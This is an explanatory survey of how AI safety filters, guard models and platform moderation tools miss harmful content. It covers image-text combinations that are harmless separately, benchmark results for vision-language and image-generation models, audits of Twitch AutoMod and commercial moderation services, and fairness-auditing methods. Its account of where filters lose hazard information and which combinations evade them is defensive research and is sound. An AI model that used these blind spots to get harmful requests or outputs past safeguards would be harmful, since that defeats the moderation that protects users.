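The two dedicated filters at the top missed most of the harmful sets. Three other commercial services, from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, caught between 10% and 30%. The general models did much better, but partly because they flagged sets more readily. With separate images, Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all the harmful sets but failed to pass a third of the harmless ones. Its reported precision implies that it called about half of the harmless sets it failed to pass unsafe and gave no usable verdict on the rest.

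Some of the low scores may have causes other than the combination. Merging the images lowered GPT-5.4's recall by 17 percentage points, so it may have lowered the commercial services' recall too. The test's seven risk categories, which include financial crime, may not match each service's own policy. Lv and colleagues also didn't test the services on single images that show the same harms openly, a comparison that would show how much harder the combinations are to detect.

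The labels somewhat favour the general models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped to check the sets, and when all three agreed, their verdict became the label. People labelled the rest. Some of these sets are hard even for people to judge, including two that MiShield got wrong. One pairs a meat market with anatomical models of organs and is labelled safe. The other pairs a butcher's counter with men examining mannequins and is labelled unsafe because it supposedly suggests human butchery.

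Harmful combinations are probably rare on a real platform, so MiShield's precision would be much lower there than in the test. If 1 in 1,000 image sets were harmful, only about 1 in 100 of the sets it flagged would be harmful. The harmless sets in the test may be more suspicious than ordinary posts, so the real number of false alarms could be lower.

*Compositional Unalignment* gives a rough idea of how rarely an everyday photograph can make an innocent-sounding question harmful. The researchers asked a model to write such a question for each of 122,218 photographs, and only 710 (0.58%) produced one that passed all the checks. Three-quarters of these involved dangerous behaviour, which a picture of a cliff or a busy road can suggest more easily than hate or fraud. The 0.58% measures how often a model can construct such a case, not how often users post one.

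### Recognizing the parts and judging the whole

A model could miss a harmful combination because it misidentifies one of the parts, or because it identifies them correctly but fails to connect them. For *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 8,187 image-text pairs. Annotators separately rated the image, the text and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models then rated the pairs on the same scale.

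The models' accuracy was about 90% when the image and the text were both unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when each was safe on its own and the pair was unsafe. Rating an unsafe pair as borderline also counted as wrong, so the lower range isn't quite the share of unsafe pairs the models caught. The models also often rated a pair too harshly when one part looked harmful, as with a disturbing historical photograph and a question about when the event happened. One would expect both kinds of error from a model that relies on its impression of each part.

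In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had rated both parts correctly. The other 66% involved a mistake about at least one part, so the models misjudge parts as well as failing to connect them. Asking the models to assess the image, then the text, then the combination improved GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.458 to 0.544 but barely changed Gemini 2.5's, which went from 0.653 to 0.643.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* uses a more tightly controlled test with 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. Both images come with the same request, and the model must say whether the combination of image and request is safe. A separate question, such as whether the light is red, checks whether the model recognized the changed detail.

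| Out of 60 image pairs | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | InternVL3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the detail in both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Gave the right safety verdict for both images | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Judged the unsafe image safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Judged it safe but recognized the hazard | 19 | 30 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 misses, the model could identify the hazard but still called the combination safe. The researchers traced where the information was lost. They ran the model on the safe and unsafe versions, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the verdict changed. When the verdict is correct, the information moves from the changed region of the image to the text after the image, and then to the last position in the input, where the model produces its answer. In the misses, too little of it reached the text. When the researchers increased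 the attention from the text positions to the most relevant parts of the image, the models caught 32 of 59 hazards they had previously missed, while none of four other methods caught more than 18.

### Measuring the interaction

*Compositional Unalignment* measures how much of a model's response comes from combining an image with a prompt. It uses 167 such pairs from the benchmark *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024). In one pair, someone who is very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the image shows a fire. The researchers compare each pair with versions that replace the image, the prompt or both with ordinary ones.

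For each version, they calculate a refusal margin R: the average log-probability of several ways to begin a refusal, minus the average log-probability of several ways to begin a helpful answer. The model leans towards refusing if R is positive. These are invented values:

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about warm hands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | −4 | −3 |
| Image of a fire | −3 | +3 |

The fire alone raises the margin by 1, and so does the prompt alone. If their effects simply added up, the margin for the two together would be −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, and the model would answer helpfully. The interaction term ξ is the part that this sum leaves out:

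ξ = R(fire, warm hands) − R(fire, ordinary) − R(ordinary, warm hands) + R(ordinary, ordinary)

Here it is 3 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 5, which is enough to turn a helpful answer into a refusal. The same calculation works for a filter if its raw "unsafe" score replaces R. If scores simply add up, ξ is always zero. In the snack example, the two blocked pairs must have a higher total score than the two allowed pairs, so the filter needs a positive interaction.

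The study also tests whether a model refuses such requests because it recognizes the combination. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave safe replies to only 26% of the items, and the researchers raised this to 70% by fine-tuning it on refusals paired with harmless questions about the same images. Several methods then found patterns in the model's internal state that perfectly separated the harmful combinations from the partly ordinary versions. But erasing one of these patterns lowered the share of safe replies by only 2.5 percentage points, while erasing random patterns lowered it by 10.5. Methods that reduced refusals much more also tended to make the replies incoherent. The model's internal state therefore contained information about which combinations were harmful, but its refusals didn't depend on that information in the form these methods found.

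*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* got a different result. Removing the pattern it had identified erased most of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts. The results may differ because the two studies gave their models different tasks. This one asked for a yes-or-no verdict on safety, as a developer would ask a guard model, while the other let a chatbot reply to the user. Its result is therefore probably more relevant to filters. Both studies suggest that a test showing that a model recognizes a hazard is poor evidence that the model will act on what it recognizes.

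### Harmless requests to image generators

Zhang and colleagues tested image generators with TwoHamsters, a set of 20,073 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but harmful together. The name refers to hamsters, which fight when they share a cage. A generator can avoid making a harmful image by recognizing the problem or by failing to draw what the user asked for. To separate these cases, the researchers report how often each model avoided the harmful combination overall and how often it did so when both concepts appeared in the image.

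| Model | Drew both concepts | Avoided the harmful combination | Avoided it when both concepts appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks much safer than the newer models mostly because it left out one of the two concepts in about half of its images. When both appeared, the image was usually harmful.

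FLUX.1's near-total failure was almost guaranteed, because Zhang and colleagues used FLUX.1 to choose the prompts. They kept a prompt only if FLUX.1's image showed the right concepts and human reviewers agreed that it had the intended meaning. This selection affects the other models' results less.

The researchers also ran safety filters on FLUX.1's harmful images and on safe ones. They don't report false-positive rates, so the last column gives rates derived from their recall, precision and accuracy figures.

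| Filter | What it reads | Harmful items caught | Safe items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | Image | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Image | 46.9% | about 1% |
| Q16 | Image | 52.9% | about 1% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | about 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.1% | about 35% |

The prompt-only filter has the highest recall of the individual filters, but it also blocks about a third of the safe items. The wording of the harmful prompts partly explains its high recall. The language model that wrote them was told to convey the risk through the interaction of the two concepts rather than just list the concepts, so some prompts may describe the harmful scene fairly openly.

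Filters can learn particular combinations of concepts more easily than the general idea. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an image filter called MultiHeaded, which initially caught 21% of the harmful images. After training, it caught 91% on concept pairs from its training data, but only 68% on new pairs. Judging by its F1 score on the new pairs, about half of the images it flagged in that test were safe. A second filter, PerspectiveVision, rose from 25% to 85% on familiar pairs and 70% on new ones. The training partly carried over to new pairs, but a developer who tests only on familiar pairs will overestimate a filter's recall.

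Lee and colleagues compared different ways of asking for the same harmful result. To build their benchmark, UniSAFE, they started with a description of a harmful image and turned it into a text request, an edit to a harmless image, a request to combine two harmless images, and a series of small edits. The table shows how often each model produced a harmful image, as judged by three AI models whose average ratings closely matched people's.

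| Model | Text request | Edit one image | Combine two images | Series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

GPT-5 produced harmful images more often when the request was spread across several parts. Gemini 2.5 did so for edits but not for combining images. OmniGen2, an open model, had the opposite pattern, as did several others, probably because they are worse at complicated editing, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in TwoHamsters. UniSAFE doesn't separate failed attempts from safe behaviour, though. These rates also describe whole systems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused image requests only by blocking them at the system level. A separate filter may have done the blocking, but the results don't show how many harmful requests reached it.

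### Whether text filters have the same problem

Most of this evidence involves images. The proof about adding scores also applies to text, but only if a filter scores pieces of text separately. A guard model that reads a whole conversation can in principle connect any two sentences in it. If a user complains about a neighbour's barking dog and later asks how many grapes would make a small dog ill, a filter that checks each message alone can't connect the two. The second message is sinister only because of the earlier complaint, and by itself it could come from a worried pet owner.

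*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* offers some evidence that the difficulty isn't specific to images. It includes 57 pairs of requests that share an image and differ in one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at the edge of a cliff. With the image, the three models judged both requests correctly in 43, 39 and 28 pairs. When the researchers replaced the image with a written caption, the numbers were 42, 38 and 24. If the models' main problem were reading images, the captions should have helped. The evidence is limited because these are general models that handle images, not filters trained on text, and a caption may leave out details that matter.

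Written policies can also prohibit combinations. *SafePyramid* includes conditional rules, which make otherwise acceptable content a violation in certain circumstances. In one example, a chatbot advises a user on collecting someone's public social media posts. The user says it is for research and asks about including location data, which triggers a requirement for written consent. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of conversations when the rules were independent, but in only 35.3% when they interacted. The interacting rules also include exceptions, which permit something that another rule prohibits, so conditional rules may account for only part of the drop. As with other exact-match scores, some of these failures wouldn't change the decision to block.

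*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) examines chatbot replies that are unsafe only because of what the user said before. It uses a separate classifier for each of five categories and combines their verdicts. When the classifiers read both the user's message and the reply, 12.2% of the replies they passed as safe were unsafe, and they wrongly flagged 14.1% of the safe replies. When they read only the reply, these rates rose to 17.6% and 20.0%. Separate category classifiers can therefore use context if each one receives it. The modest difference suggests that many of the unsafe replies also contain clues in their own wording, so a filter could catch them without interpreting the message and reply together.

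## Audits of moderation filters by category and target group

Platforms seldom publish error rates for their filters, so outsiders measure them through black-box audits, in which they send test messages and record the filter's decisions without seeing the model or its training data. Several audits break down their results by category and by the group that a message targets, which reveals weaknesses that don't show in an overall score. None of them measures an excess miss rate, though the Twitch auditors had most of what they needed to do so.

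### Testing Twitch's filters in private channels

AutoMod, a tool on the live-streaming site Twitch, holds back unwanted chat messages. Streamers choose which kinds of content to block and how strictly, on a scale from 0 to 4. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited four of its filters: misogyny; hate based on disability; hate based on race, ethnicity and religion; and hate based on sex, sexuality and gender. AutoMod applies the union rule to the active filters.

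The researchers chose Twitch partly because they could open channels that nobody else would watch, which kept the hateful test messages away from real users. They used three bots. One posted messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and the third received Twitch's notice of each blocked message, which gave the offending words and a category such as racism. In December 2024 and January 2025 they sent about 300,000 messages, using over 107,000 comments from four datasets. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the researchers created 30 accounts. The test messages broke Twitch's terms of service, and the researchers told the company their findings before publishing.

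With all four filters on the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages:

| Dataset | Content | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written text, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets that imply hatred indirectly | 6% | 3% |
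| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The most worrying result is on DynaHate, where AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless messages equally often and so did no better than blocking 41% of messages at random.

Recall can be just as low on ordinary posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Gummadi, Weber and Dash, 2026) found that the default moderation service on Bluesky, a social network, caught 22.2% of the harmful content in a random sample, with a precision of 83.7%. The two recall figures aren't directly comparable, since the Bluesky audit covered many kinds of harm and the Twitch audit covered only hate. But the Bluesky result suggests that difficult test sets aren't the only reason for low recall.

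### The weakest filter depends on the test set

Shukla and colleagues also turned on one filter at a time and sent it hateful messages from its own category. The table shows the share each filter caught.

| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
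| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

The disability filter has the lowest overall recall, but on DynaHate it has the highest. Its overall recall is low because nearly four-fifths of the disability messages came from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly. If each dataset counts equally, the disability filter has the highest average recall, at 23%, and the filter for race, ethnicity and religion has the lowest, at 15%. A developer who looked only at overall recall could easily spend time fixing the wrong filter.

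### Messages that never reached AutoMod

Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor produced a notice. Most contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that Twitch removes them before they reach AutoMod. The audit counts these messages as caught, which makes it harder to tell how well the filters themselves work.

The earlier stage accounts for 1.5% of the misogyny results, 6.1% for disability, 22.0% for race, ethnicity and religion, and 54.8% for sex, sexuality and gender. The paper describes these figures as shares of all the examples. But if the recall figures include the messages removed early, 54.8% must be a share of the blocked messages, because AutoMod and the earlier stage together caught only 17.5% of the sex, sexuality and gender messages. On this reading, the filter for that category caught only about 8% of its messages by itself, which would make it the weakest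 of the four, although its overall recall is the second highest.

The earlier stage also helps some groups more than others. The researchers turned off the filter for race, ethnicity and religion and looked at what Twitch still blocked in SBIC and DynaHate. The earlier stage accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims. Variants of the n-word were among the most common words in the removed messages. A list of banned words can therefore raise recall for one group even if the filter is no better at recognising hatred of that group.

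With all four filters on, recall was highest for hate against men, Black people and people with mental disabilities. The "men" group is misleading because it consists of 353 DynaHate messages about gay, Asian or Black men. Since it pools three intersectional groups, its recall doesn't measure how well AutoMod detects hate against men in general or against any one of the three.

### Slurs and harmless uses

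To find out what triggers the filters, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had let through. In each post, they changed only the name of the targeted group, replacing it with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110, so the slurs must have triggered the blocks.

Twitch's guidelines allow people to use sensitive words in an empowering way. The researchers had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, including one that said LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences on its middle setting and 98.5% on its strictest. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the strictest setting raised recall only from 6.3% to 6.4%. The harmless sentences were deliberately hard, so these block rates are a poor estimate of how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in ordinary chat. Still, a stricter setting seems to block more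 harmless messages while catching hardly any more implicit hate.

Newer filters also misclassify harmless uses of sensitive words. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested several systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, perhaps partly because its developers designed it for chatbot conversations. Across the systems, agreement with the annotators was lowest for the n-word, where it was mostly no better than chance.

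Chance and Chang also added a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This lowered the model's average score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory uses. The change reduced false alarms at the risk of missing more real abuse.

### How the Twitch set-up could isolate overlap

AutoMod's categories depend on the group a message targets, so a hateful message about Black women can fall under two filters. Shukla and colleagues put DynaHate messages about Black women in the test sets for both misogyny and race, but put messages about Muslim women only in the misogyny set. When only the misogyny filter is on, a message about Muslim women that it doesn't flag counts as a miss, even if the filter for race, ethnicity and religion would have caught it.

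The researchers avoided this problem in the results by target group by turning on all four filters. This is a fair way to measure how well AutoMod protects each group, but it doesn't show whether messages that fall under two filters are harder to catch than those that fall under one.

They did run another test that comes close. For each category, they turned on every filter except the matching one, to check that the test messages really belonged to that category. AutoMod blocked few of them, except in the set for sex, sexuality and gender, where the earlier stage was responsible. An auditor could use the same switches to study overlap:

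1. Write each test message in three versions, which insult women, Black people and Black women in otherwise identical words, without slurs.
2. Send all three versions with the filters off, and discard the set if the earlier stage removes any of them.
3. Send the remaining messages with only the misogyny filter on, then with only the filter for race, ethnicity and religion.
4. Send them again with both filters on to confirm that AutoMod follows the union rule.

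Here are invented results for 100 sets of messages:

| Target of the insult | Blocked by misogyny filter | Blocked by race filter | Blocked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Black people | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Black women | 20 | 18 | 26 |

AutoMod would miss 70% of the insults to women, 75% of those to Black people and 74% of those to Black women, an excess miss rate of 4 percentage points. The separate columns show that this excess arises because the misogyny filter catches 10 fewer messages when the insult mentions race. The race filter catches 18, but the misogyny filter has already blocked 12 of these, so the race filter makes up only 6 of the 10.

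One run for each setting might be enough, because AutoMod's decisions didn't change when the researchers sent the same messages in a different order.

### Missed hate and over-blocking at commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from another company. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They sent over five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows results for SBIC, where much of the hate is implicit, and HateXplain, whose posts are short and more explicit.

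| Service | SBIC: hate missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25.1% | 12.9% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google | 22.4% | 50.3% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 42.0% | 32.0% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 53.4% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective API | 55.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

On HateXplain, every service missed less hate and flagged more harmless posts than on the other dataset, as one would expect if explicit words drive the scores. Google missed the least hate on both datasets, but it also flagged the most harmless posts.

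Miss rates alone can make a service's treatment of a particular group look much better than it is. On 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. So it missed at most 15 of the hateful texts, a miss rate of no more than 7.5%, but it also flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

The SBIC results also allow a rough comparison with Twitch's AutoMod. AutoMod and OpenAI's service both flagged 9% of harmless posts, but AutoMod missed 81% of hateful posts and OpenAI's service missed 53%. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different samples and different rules for deciding what counted as hateful.

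### Changing only the target group

A filter's results may differ between groups in a dataset because the hateful messages about one group are subtler than those about another. To control for this, Hartmann and colleagues made about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a marginalised group or a majority group. On average, a sentence scored 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it mentioned gay people than when it mentioned the majority group. For the broader LGBTQ+ label, the difference was only 0.05. Sentences with Latino terms usually scored slightly lower than the same sentences with "white".

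The researchers changed one attribute at a time and left intersectional groups to future work. An auditor could extend the method by comparing the same sentence about white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The interaction term used for images and prompts would then show whether the service responds to the combination of race and gender.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the services' errors and found that some were due to wrong labels in the datasets. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not to be. Wrong labels matter most in small cells, where a few can change the result.

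Audits like this are slow because services limit the rate of queries. At Perspective API's limit of one query per second, a million queries take more than 11 days. Identifying the words that contributed most to the errors took two weeks of continuous queries for Perspective API and Microsoft's service. A company can also change its model at any time, so the researchers repeated their first two experiments a few months later and got consistent results. Even a repeated audit goes out of date, though. Chance and Chang report that Perspective API is now deprecated.

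### Harm categories in different Arabic dialects

On SalamahBench, an Arabic safety benchmark, Abdelnasser and colleagues found that the Arabic language model ALLaM 2 gave unsafe replies at an average rate of 7.4% in Modern Standard Arabic and 8.3% in Moroccan Arabic. Some individual categories changed much more than the average. The rate rose from 22.9% to 40.4% for intellectual property and fell from 19.5% to 14.3% for indiscriminate weapons. The researchers marked comparisons in which fewer than six prompts had different outcomes in the two varieties, because some samples were too small to interpret.

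To check the guard models' judgments, human experts labelled 1,440 of the replies as safe or unsafe. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the guards' recall and accuracy.

| Guard model | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0% | about 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 23.4% | about 4% |
| PolyGuard | 6.7% | about 3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 28.5% | about 3% |

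The majority vote did far worse than Qwen3Guard alone, because the vote could not flag a reply unless at least one of the two weaker models flagged it.

Qwen3Guard's errors also varied by category. It caught all 33 unsafe replies about sex-related crimes but also flagged 27 of the 87 safe ones. For defamation, it caught 35 of 43 unsafe replies and flagged 1 of 77 safe ones. The shares of unsafe and safe replies flagged are both probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many replies that at least one guard had flagged.

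The guard results can't show whether the guards work less well in some dialects, because the models answered almost entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, even when the question was in a dialect. Only 22 of the 1,440 replies were in a regional variety. Each prompt also has just one harm category, so the benchmark doesn't test overlap between categories.

### What one layer flags and another lets through

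Developers often filter text twice, first when they choose training data and again when people use the finished model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters with three guard models on sentences from the web. Two of the training-data filters are word lists, one for slurs and one for sexual terms, and the other two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language.

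All four filters passed 257,210 of the sentences. Each guard model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of these as unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4.2%, but the categories they flagged differed. Intellectual property and privacy made up 69% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts, while 75% of those from another guard, MD-Judge, concerned toxicity and the representation of social groups. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts, politically sensitive topics and sexual content. The training-data filters aren't designed to detect privacy violations, so whether a later layer catches them depends on the guard model.

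Some of these extra flags are probably false alarms. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged and 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. These percentages differ from ordinary false-positive rates because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators judged whether to remove each sentence from training data, not whether it broke a safety policy.

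Flag rates also differed between groups. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rate was 30.1% for women and 19.4% for men. It flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because they cover only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. The list of sexual terms had flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, so Llama Guard may have reacted to sexual content rather than to the region. Changing only the place name in each sentence would help separate the two explanations. Stranisci and colleagues also report gender and region separately, so their results don't show whether the guard models treat mentions of East Asian women, for example, differently from other mentions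 of women or of East Asia.

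## What subgroup-fairness auditing contributes

Filter audits usually report results for one attribute at a time, such as gender or region, or for a few combinations that the auditors picked in advance. Algorithmic fairness researchers have studied how to search a huge number of combinations for the one a classifier treats worst. They were mostly thinking of decisions about people, such as loans and parole, but much of the mathematics applies to any classifier.

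### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and, independently, by gender. A classifier accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else:

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white | 50% | 50% | 50% |

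A classifier can accept every Black man and white woman while rejecting every Black woman and white man. If the four groups are the same size, checking race and gender separately shows no difference in acceptance rates. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it. Error rates calculated separately by race and gender can hide the same pattern. If half the people in each group deserve acceptance, the false-positive rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women.

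*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects the example to *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would multiply. By contrast, Facebook's hate speech rules protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes, so Black women were a protected class of their own, according to a 2017 ProPublica report cited by Kearns and colleagues. Facebook listed eight attributes, which can be combined in 256 ways even without counting different races or religions separately.

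### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues give each group g a score. For false positives,

score(g) = P(item is in g and is truly negative) × |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate in g|

The classifier passes if no group in a chosen family scores above a tolerance γ, where a group's score is its share multiplied by the gap between its rate and the average. For a filter's miss rate, the share would count truly violating items. Another version compares acceptance rates and uses the group's share of the whole population. In the example, Black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points above average, so they score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

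The audit has to be limited to groups with a fairly simple description, such as combinations of attributes. Otherwise, any imperfect classifier would fail, because an auditor could always point to the group of people it had misclassified. Error rates in small groups are also hard to estimate. Multiplying by the group's share, a weighting that Hsu and colleagues call "a concession", deals with this problem.

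The concession is large for rare combinations. In the earlier test set of 10,000 violating items, the filter caught none of the 200 that broke two rules. That cell's share is 0.02 and its recall is 95 points below average, so it scores 0.019 and passes a tolerance of 0.02. Every cell with less than 2% of the items would pass, because the gap can't exceed 1. If the audit set also contained 90,000 permitted messages, the share would fall to 0.002 and the score to 0.0019. An auditor can avoid this further dilution by calculating shares among violating items only.

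Lowering the tolerance doesn't solve the problem. A tolerance of 0.001 would catch the cell, but it would also flag a category that makes up half the violating items and has a miss rate only a quarter of a percentage point above average.

### Training a second model to find the worst group

An auditor can calculate every score when there are only a few groups. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, but the data needed grows much more slowly. Kearns and colleagues point out that estimating all the scores to within ε takes a sample proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of attributes. In a rare cell, however, a small error in the score can mean a large error in the gap. If a cell has 2% of the items, an error of 0.01 in its score corresponds to an error of 50 percentage points in its gap.

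The remaining difficulty is computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner looks for a good rule in a family of rules without assuming that any of them fits the data perfectly. A weak learner has to beat guessing only slightly, and only when some rule in the family beats it by a larger margin.

If a classifier treats a group differently, membership in that group helps to predict the classifier's decisions. If the classifier accepts half of all people, the rule "accepted if in g, rejected otherwise" predicts its decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2 × score(g), as long as the group's acceptance rate is above average. For Black men this gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 75%, which is correct because the rule is wrong only about white women. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group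 that the classifier treats differently. The same argument works for error rates if the auditor keeps only the truly negative or truly violating items.

Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so auditing is too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can audit every dataset, even when the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Hsu and colleagues show that auditing can be hard even when the data follow a normal distribution and each group lies on one side of a flat boundary. This can be true even if the auditor only has to say whether a mistreated group exists. However, they found an efficient approximate method for when the boundary passes through the centre of the data.

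These hardness results matter little for pairs of policy categories, because a computer can calculate the miss rates for all 78 pairs of thirteen categories almost instantly. They matter when an auditor freely combines categories with many other attributes, such as language, topic and target group, or when the groups are regions in a space of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

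In practice, Kearns and colleagues train a second model as the auditor. For a filter, their method would work like this:

1. Keep only the violating messages and record whether the filter missed each one.
2. Give each message a value of 1 if the filter missed it and 0 if not, minus the overall miss rate. If that rate is 10%, a missed message gets +0.9 and a caught one gets −0.1.
3. Train a simple model to predict this value from the message's attributes. The messages with a predicted value above zero are the suspect group.
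4. Measure the group's miss rate on fresh messages.

A group's values add up to its size times its gap. For example, a group of 200 messages with 60 misses has a total of 60 × 0.9 − 140 × 0.1 = 40, which is 200 times its 20-point gap. A model that searches for the highest total is therefore searching for the highest score. The last step guards against groups that look bad only by chance. Kearns and colleagues skipped it in their experiment because they treated their dataset as the whole population.

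In that experiment, a classifier predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. The auditor was a linear regression that could use 18 attributes, mostly about race. Training the classifier against this auditor produced a range of trade-offs, from 21% error with no unfairness to 12% error with a worst unfairness score of 0.025. That score is larger than it looks, because it could mean a 25-point gap for a group containing a tenth of the communities.

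Hsu and colleagues object that regression is not guaranteed to find the worst group, even in principle. The auditor can check anything the second model finds, but there may still be a badly treated group when it finds nothing.

### Measures that don't weight by size

The obvious way to protect rare cells is to drop the weighting. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest value of a measure across all subgroups by the highest. A filter that catches nothing in one cell has a ratio of zero, however rare the cell is.

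The worst result in a subgroup audit is noisy, because it often comes from a small cell that did badly by chance. Suppose a filter misses exactly 10% of messages in each of 78 cells, and the auditor tests 20 messages per cell. There is a 59% chance at least one cell will show a miss rate of 30% or more. Another cell will almost certainly show 0%, so the filter appears to have a large gap between cells when it has none.

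*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common summaries of group differences, including the gap between the best and worst group, are biased upwards, most of all when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't fix this because each resample adds noise to estimates that are already too spread out. On a standard income dataset, the usual measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups that were no longer significant after the paper's correction.

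Their correction uses the variance of the error rates across groups. The expected variance of the observed rates is the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so an auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. In the example with 20 messages per cell, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045, or a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. This is a good way to test whether cells differ at all, but it doesn't identify the cell that needs fixing.

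*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes another compromise, called probabilistic fairness, which limits the share of the population that can be in groups with a large gap. It can miss small groups, much as weighting by size does, since a cell with a large gap but only 2% of the messages would pass any limit above 2%.

In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise. They divide each group's result by the noise expected for a group of that size, which is roughly equivalent to weighting by the square root of size. Their measure is for calibration, but the same idea applies to miss rates. The table shows three cells from an invented set of 10,000 violating messages, of which the filter misses 10%.

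| Message violates | Messages | Miss rate | Gap × share | Gap × √share | Gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | 4,000 | 15% | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| Harassment and privacy | 200 | 55% | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.45 |
| Privacy and self-harm | 5 | 60% | 0.0003 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

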